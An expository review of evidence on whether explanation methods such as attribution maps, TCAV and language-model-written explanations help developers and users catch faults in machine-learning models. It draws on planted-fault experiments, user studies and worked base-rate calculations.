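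Showing that an explanation method catches most errors requires a list of errors compiled without using that method. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the method flags. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases it flags, matters too, because a method could catch every error by flagging every model. Researchers can't calculate either rate from published success stories, because these leave out the errors that nobody found. If explanations exposed 20 errors in a hospital's models, they would have caught 80% of a total of 25, but only 10% of a total of 200.

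Researchers can plant faults in a model and measure how many the explanations reveal, but that detection rate applies only to the planted faults. To estimate the rate for real models, they would also have to know how common each kind of fault is.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine an image classifier that recognised horses. On some pictures, the attribution maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared on many horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and attribution maps highlighted text markers outside the lungs.

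*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the watermark result with a deliberately introduced fault. Every photograph of a face has a corner watermark whose transparency depends on whether the person is smiling. LRP maps highlight the watermark, and for some smiling faces the model seems not to use the mouth at all.

Most practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues also reported benefits. But developers can report only the faults they noticed, so their answers don't show how many they missed.

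The horse and COVID-19 cases both had evidence besides the maps. Editing a picture confirmed the fault in the horse case, and testing on X-rays from other hospitals revealed the fault in the COVID-19 case. That test would have exposed the problem without any maps, though it wouldn't have suggested the cause. These cases show that maps can give a developer something to test, but they don't show how often this happens.

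### Results by type of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of attribution methods on image classifiers with four kinds of planted fault. It compared attribution maps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Fault | How the researchers produced it | What the attribution maps showed |
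| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
| Wrong training labels | Swapped 10% of the labels | Little change: a picture's maps with the right and the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73–0.99 |
| Lost weights | Replaced learned weights with starting values, from the top layer down | Little change for guided backpropagation and several related methods |
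| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Often similar-looking maps, though most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

The background fault is the only one the methods clearly detected. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo forest with no animals in them, so it had certainly learned to use the background, though it may have used the animal as well. This result answers Zhou and colleagues' objection that a model trained on the pictures with animals might recognise the animal and ignore the background.

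The maps' scores depend on the reference map used. One reference put all the importance on the background. Most methods had a similarity to it of 0.44–0.70, but VarGrad had 0.08. A second reference weighted the background by the method's own attribution for a background with no animal. VarGrad then scored highest, at 0.98. Comparison with the second reference largely tests whether a method gives the background the same attribution with and without an animal, which is easier than finding the fault.

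The maps may have been faithful despite the result for wrong labels. A network that has memorised "bird" for one picture of a dog may still respond to the dog's shape. A faithful map would then highlight the dog under either label, so this kind of map is a poor way to find the mistake.

#### What the testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

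| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model relying on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong training labels most firmly, mainly because of its wrong predictions, not the maps. Wrong predictions were also the main reason for rejecting the models with lost weights and unfamiliar inputs. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, this model's median rating was the same as the sound model's.

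The participants could recognise dog breeds, so they could judge the labels for themselves. The researchers note that people might rely more on attributions in a task they know nothing about. But they would also find it harder to tell whether a highlighted feature should matter.

### Known and unknown spurious features

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can check whether the explanation map highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help a developer who has no such suspicion. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The spurious features they planted were a visible hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

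They first checked that each model depended on its planted feature. They added the feature to pictures that the model had not assigned to the associated class, and measured how often the model then chose that class. A model counted as flawed if it did so more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for every feature and class.

For pictures with a tag, the researchers compared each map with one that highlighted only the tag. The map should resemble this reference if the model is flawed, but not if it is sound.

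| Method | Bone age, flawed model | Bone age, sound model | Dog breeds, flawed model | Dog breeds, sound model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlight the tag when the model uses it, but many also highlight it when the model doesn't. For dog breeds, the gradient maps resembled the reference slightly more for the sound model than for the flawed one. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for flawed models, although its maps depend little on a network's later layers. These maps tend to highlight sharp edges, such as those of a tag, whether or not the model uses them. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

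For unknown features, the researchers compared the flawed and sound models' maps for pictures without the planted feature, and concluded that the maps would not alert a developer. The scores support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. They say high similarity would mean that the fault was hidden, but similarity was only 0.32–0.42 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. However, a developer has only one model, so she has no second map to compare with, and a difference alone wouldn't tell her what was wrong.

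#### The blinded study

An experiment with 200 people is better evidence about unknown features. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features, and used the same five-point scale as in 2020. A control group saw only predictions. The other groups saw SmoothGrad maps, the training examples that most influenced the output, or results from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses.

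| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when given a warning. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of, so this success depended on knowing what to test.

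The table also contains some evidence for the defence. People who saw only predictions rated the flawed model 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 3, one point below the sound model. That gap might make a cautious company recheck the model, but it is far from showing that most people would catch the fault.

The students in the wolf experiment did much better, even though nobody had warned them about snow. But the snow was visible in the pictures they looked at, easy to name, and obviously not part of a wolf. A developer whose test pictures contain no hospital tags has no similar clue that the model relies on them.

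### Watermarks that the model ignores

If attribution maps highlight a watermark whatever the model has learned, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a fault. An experiment from February 2026, which Haufe and colleagues cite, tested this possibility directly. The experimenters used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent, light-coloured logo, and trained networks under three conditions:

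- In the confounded condition, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
- In the balanced condition, half of each had it, so it was no help.
- In the third condition, no training picture had it.

They then explained the networks' outputs for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients), Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two variants of LRP. For each map they computed

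relative importance = average importance of a pixel in the watermark area / average importance of a pixel in the whole picture

ignoring signs. When a picture had the watermark, the ratio was around 2 in all three conditions. When it didn't, the ratio was around 1. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it even more importance than the others did.

In a comparison of the confounded and balanced conditions, the presence of a watermark explained 61–70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained only 2–3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, also responded strongly to watermarked pictures.

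A second experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles changed the lightness of whole pictures. Networks trained on data where lightness helped to predict the label scored 0.97 on similar data, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer helped, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They had clearly learned to rely on lightness. But for every explanation method except Deconvolution, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

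#### Why bright pixels get more importance

The formula for integrated gradients explains part of this. With a black baseline, where every pixel is 0, a pixel's attribution is its brightness multiplied by the average gradient. If the average gradient stays the same, a watermark that raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles its attribution, even when the network uses that pixel only to recognise cats.

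The experimenters then reversed the colour coding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks, with little change in accuracy. Under this coding, the same watermark lowers the pixel's value from 0.6 to 0.2, so the pixel's attribution should fall to a third of what it would be without the watermark. With Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant, watermarks now lowered the ratio in all three conditions, and with integrated gradients they lowered it in two. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave watermarks extra importance, apparently because these two methods respond to sharp edges.

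#### Does ignoring signs hide the difference?

One objection is that the ratio discards information by treating positive and negative attributions alike. Suppose a watermark covers four pixels. Each pixel might get +0.2 towards "dog" in a network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, while the four might get +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 in a network that ignores it. Both totals are 0.8 without the signs, but with them the first is 0.8 and the second is 0. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that signed attributions are equally uninformative.

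The objection is sound, but it helps a developer less than it might seem to. Many attribution maps show only the size of each value, not its sign, and few people could add up thousands of small positive and negative values by eye. A program could add them up, but with a black baseline the total would include the effect of everything else in that area. Using the same picture without the watermark as the baseline would isolate the watermark's effect, but with a complete method the total is then just the difference between the model's outputs for the two pictures, which the developer could compute directly.

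The 2–3% also makes the maps look less informative than they are, because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from whether a picture has a watermark. For one LRP variant, the presence of a watermark explained 70% of the variation and the network's training explained 3%, or about a tenth of the remaining 30%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, someone judging from a single score could tell the two kinds of network apart about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Averaging scores over many pictures would improve accuracy, but the person judging would have to train a sound network to know what score to expect from one.

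The results cover one type of fairly small network, default settings and five methods that pass signals back through the network. They don't cover methods that only query the model, such as LIME. The experimenters also didn't control how much importance the cats and dogs themselves received.

The horse classifier still had a real fault, because pasting the watermark onto a car changed its output. But the experiment weakens the claim that LRP revealed what this particular network had learned. A map that highlights watermarks in every network can still help people notice a watermark, but so can an edge detector or a careful look at the training pictures.

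### How many alarms are true

Even a check with a good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if few models are flawed. If a company has 1,000 models and 10% are flawed, a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% would flag about 80 flawed models and 270 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound models | 270 | 630 | 900 |
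| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The check catches most of the flawed models, but only 80 of its 350 alarms (23%) are true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9%. These rates are invented, and the similarity scores from Adebayo and colleagues can't replace them, because those scores measure how alike two maps look, not how often a person would raise an alarm.

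The numbers also give some support to the pragmatic argument that a flawed check is better than none. If the company investigated 350 models at random, it would expect to find 35 flawed ones, while investigating the 350 flagged models finds 80. If each investigation reliably shows whether a model is flawed, the company needs about 4.4 investigations to find each flawed model using the check. That is probably worthwhile for models that diagnose cancer.

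However, the argument assumes that the company would otherwise do nothing. A flawed check can do harm when people skip a better one because of a clean result. Suppose the company could test every model on data from another hospital, and that this test alone would catch 90 of the 100 flawed models. If it tests only the models that the explanations flag, it tests 80 of the flawed ones and catches about 72. It saves 650 tests but misses 28 flawed models instead of 10.

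The argument also requires the check to flag flawed models more often than sound ones. If a map highlights watermarks regardless of what the model has learned, the check flags flawed and sound models at nearly the same rate, and investigating the flagged ones is hardly better than choosing models at random.

### Combining several methods

How much it helps to combine several explanation methods depends on whether they miss the same faults. If three methods each catch 60% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch about 94%. If they all miss the same faults, together they still catch only 60%.

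The tests with planted faults suggest that different methods miss many of the same faults. All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, and none clearly exposed the wrong training labels. Suppose a quarter of all faults are undetectable by any method, and each method independently catches 80% of the rest. Each method then catches 60% overall, but all three together catch only 74%, and adding more methods could not raise this above 75%.

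False alarms also accumulate. If each of the three methods has an independent false-alarm rate of 30%, 66% of sound models will trigger at least one alarm. If 10% of models are flawed and the methods miss faults independently, together they catch 94% of the flawed models, but only 14% of the models they flag are flawed. If the company acts only when all three methods raise an alarm, 47% of the flagged models are flawed, but it catches only 22% of the flawed models.

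### Catching a single wrong output

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often people catch a model's wrong outputs. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with students, who were paid for correct answers.

In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or text written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. In the analysed answers where the AI was wrong, participants were right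 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 people. One used the visual puzzles and the other logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each person saw ten AI answers, six right and four wrong. The table shows how often people corrected the wrong answers and kept the right ones.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Overall accuracy |
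| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 37.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Language model's explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 36.2% | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |

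No group corrected most of the AI's mistakes. People noticed more mistakes than the first column of percentages shows, because correcting one also required finding the right answer. People without AI help solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles, so many could have suspected a mistake without being able to fix it.

On the logic questions, language model explanations clearly helped people correct more wrong answers and keep more right ones. The people who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. However, the paper reports the same test statistic for the difference in corrections and the difference in overall accuracy. That would be an unlikely coincidence, so one of the two may be a copying error.

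#### Two versions of the paper

The paper's first version had a more dramatic message. It was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract claimed that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that compares the versions. The revision of August 2026 dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

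The revision keeps the figures of 16.2% and 37.5% for the visual puzzles but reports that the differences in corrections between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the groups were equally good, because each had only 20 people and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many they needed. The groups also saw different mistakes, and one set may have been easier to spot. The group with written explanations saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group with probabilities saw answers from a network trained on such puzzles.

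#### When an explanation makes checking easier

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations help more with logic questions than with visual puzzles because logic questions are also in words. If an explanation points to a hidden assumption in an argument, the reader can look for it in the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to match the explanation to the shapes. The researchers caution that the two experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of its explanations, so they can't isolate the cause.

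Earlier experiments fit this idea. SmarterArticles describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People weighed the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking easier.

An explanation that a reader can check as an argument can help her even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that an accurate description of how a model reached a wrong answer can also fail to make the user reject that answer. The paper cites evidence that specific explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

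*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a trial. People relied on an AI model's predictions more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap was clearest when they saw no explanation. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

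In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and Wang (2026) cite earlier experiments in which explanations made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes. They propose studying how users reason with explanations, because a correct attribution is little help to someone who misreads it.

#### The same skill with a better model

Whether people improve on an AI model also depends on how often it is wrong. With language model explanations, participants corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers to the logic questions and abandoned 10.8% of the right ones. If these rates held for a model that was right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, people would correct about 24 of the 50 wrong ones but abandon about 103 of the 950 right ones. Their accuracy would be 87%, compared with 95% if they always followed the model.

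At these rates, people improve on the model only if it is right less than about 81% of the time. They might follow a more accurate model more readily and so reject fewer of its correct answers, but they might then also miss more of its mistakes.

### How few methods anyone tests on people

Most explanation methods lack such evidence. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade, looking for evidence that people could understand the explanations, according to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report. Only 253 papers mentioned evaluation with people, and 126 (0.7%) supported their claims with such tests. The researchers had expected 30–40%.

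Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers from three leading conferences, so the share depends heavily on which papers are counted. Both figures also include studies of whether people understand or like an explanation, which may not measure whether it helps them catch more errors.
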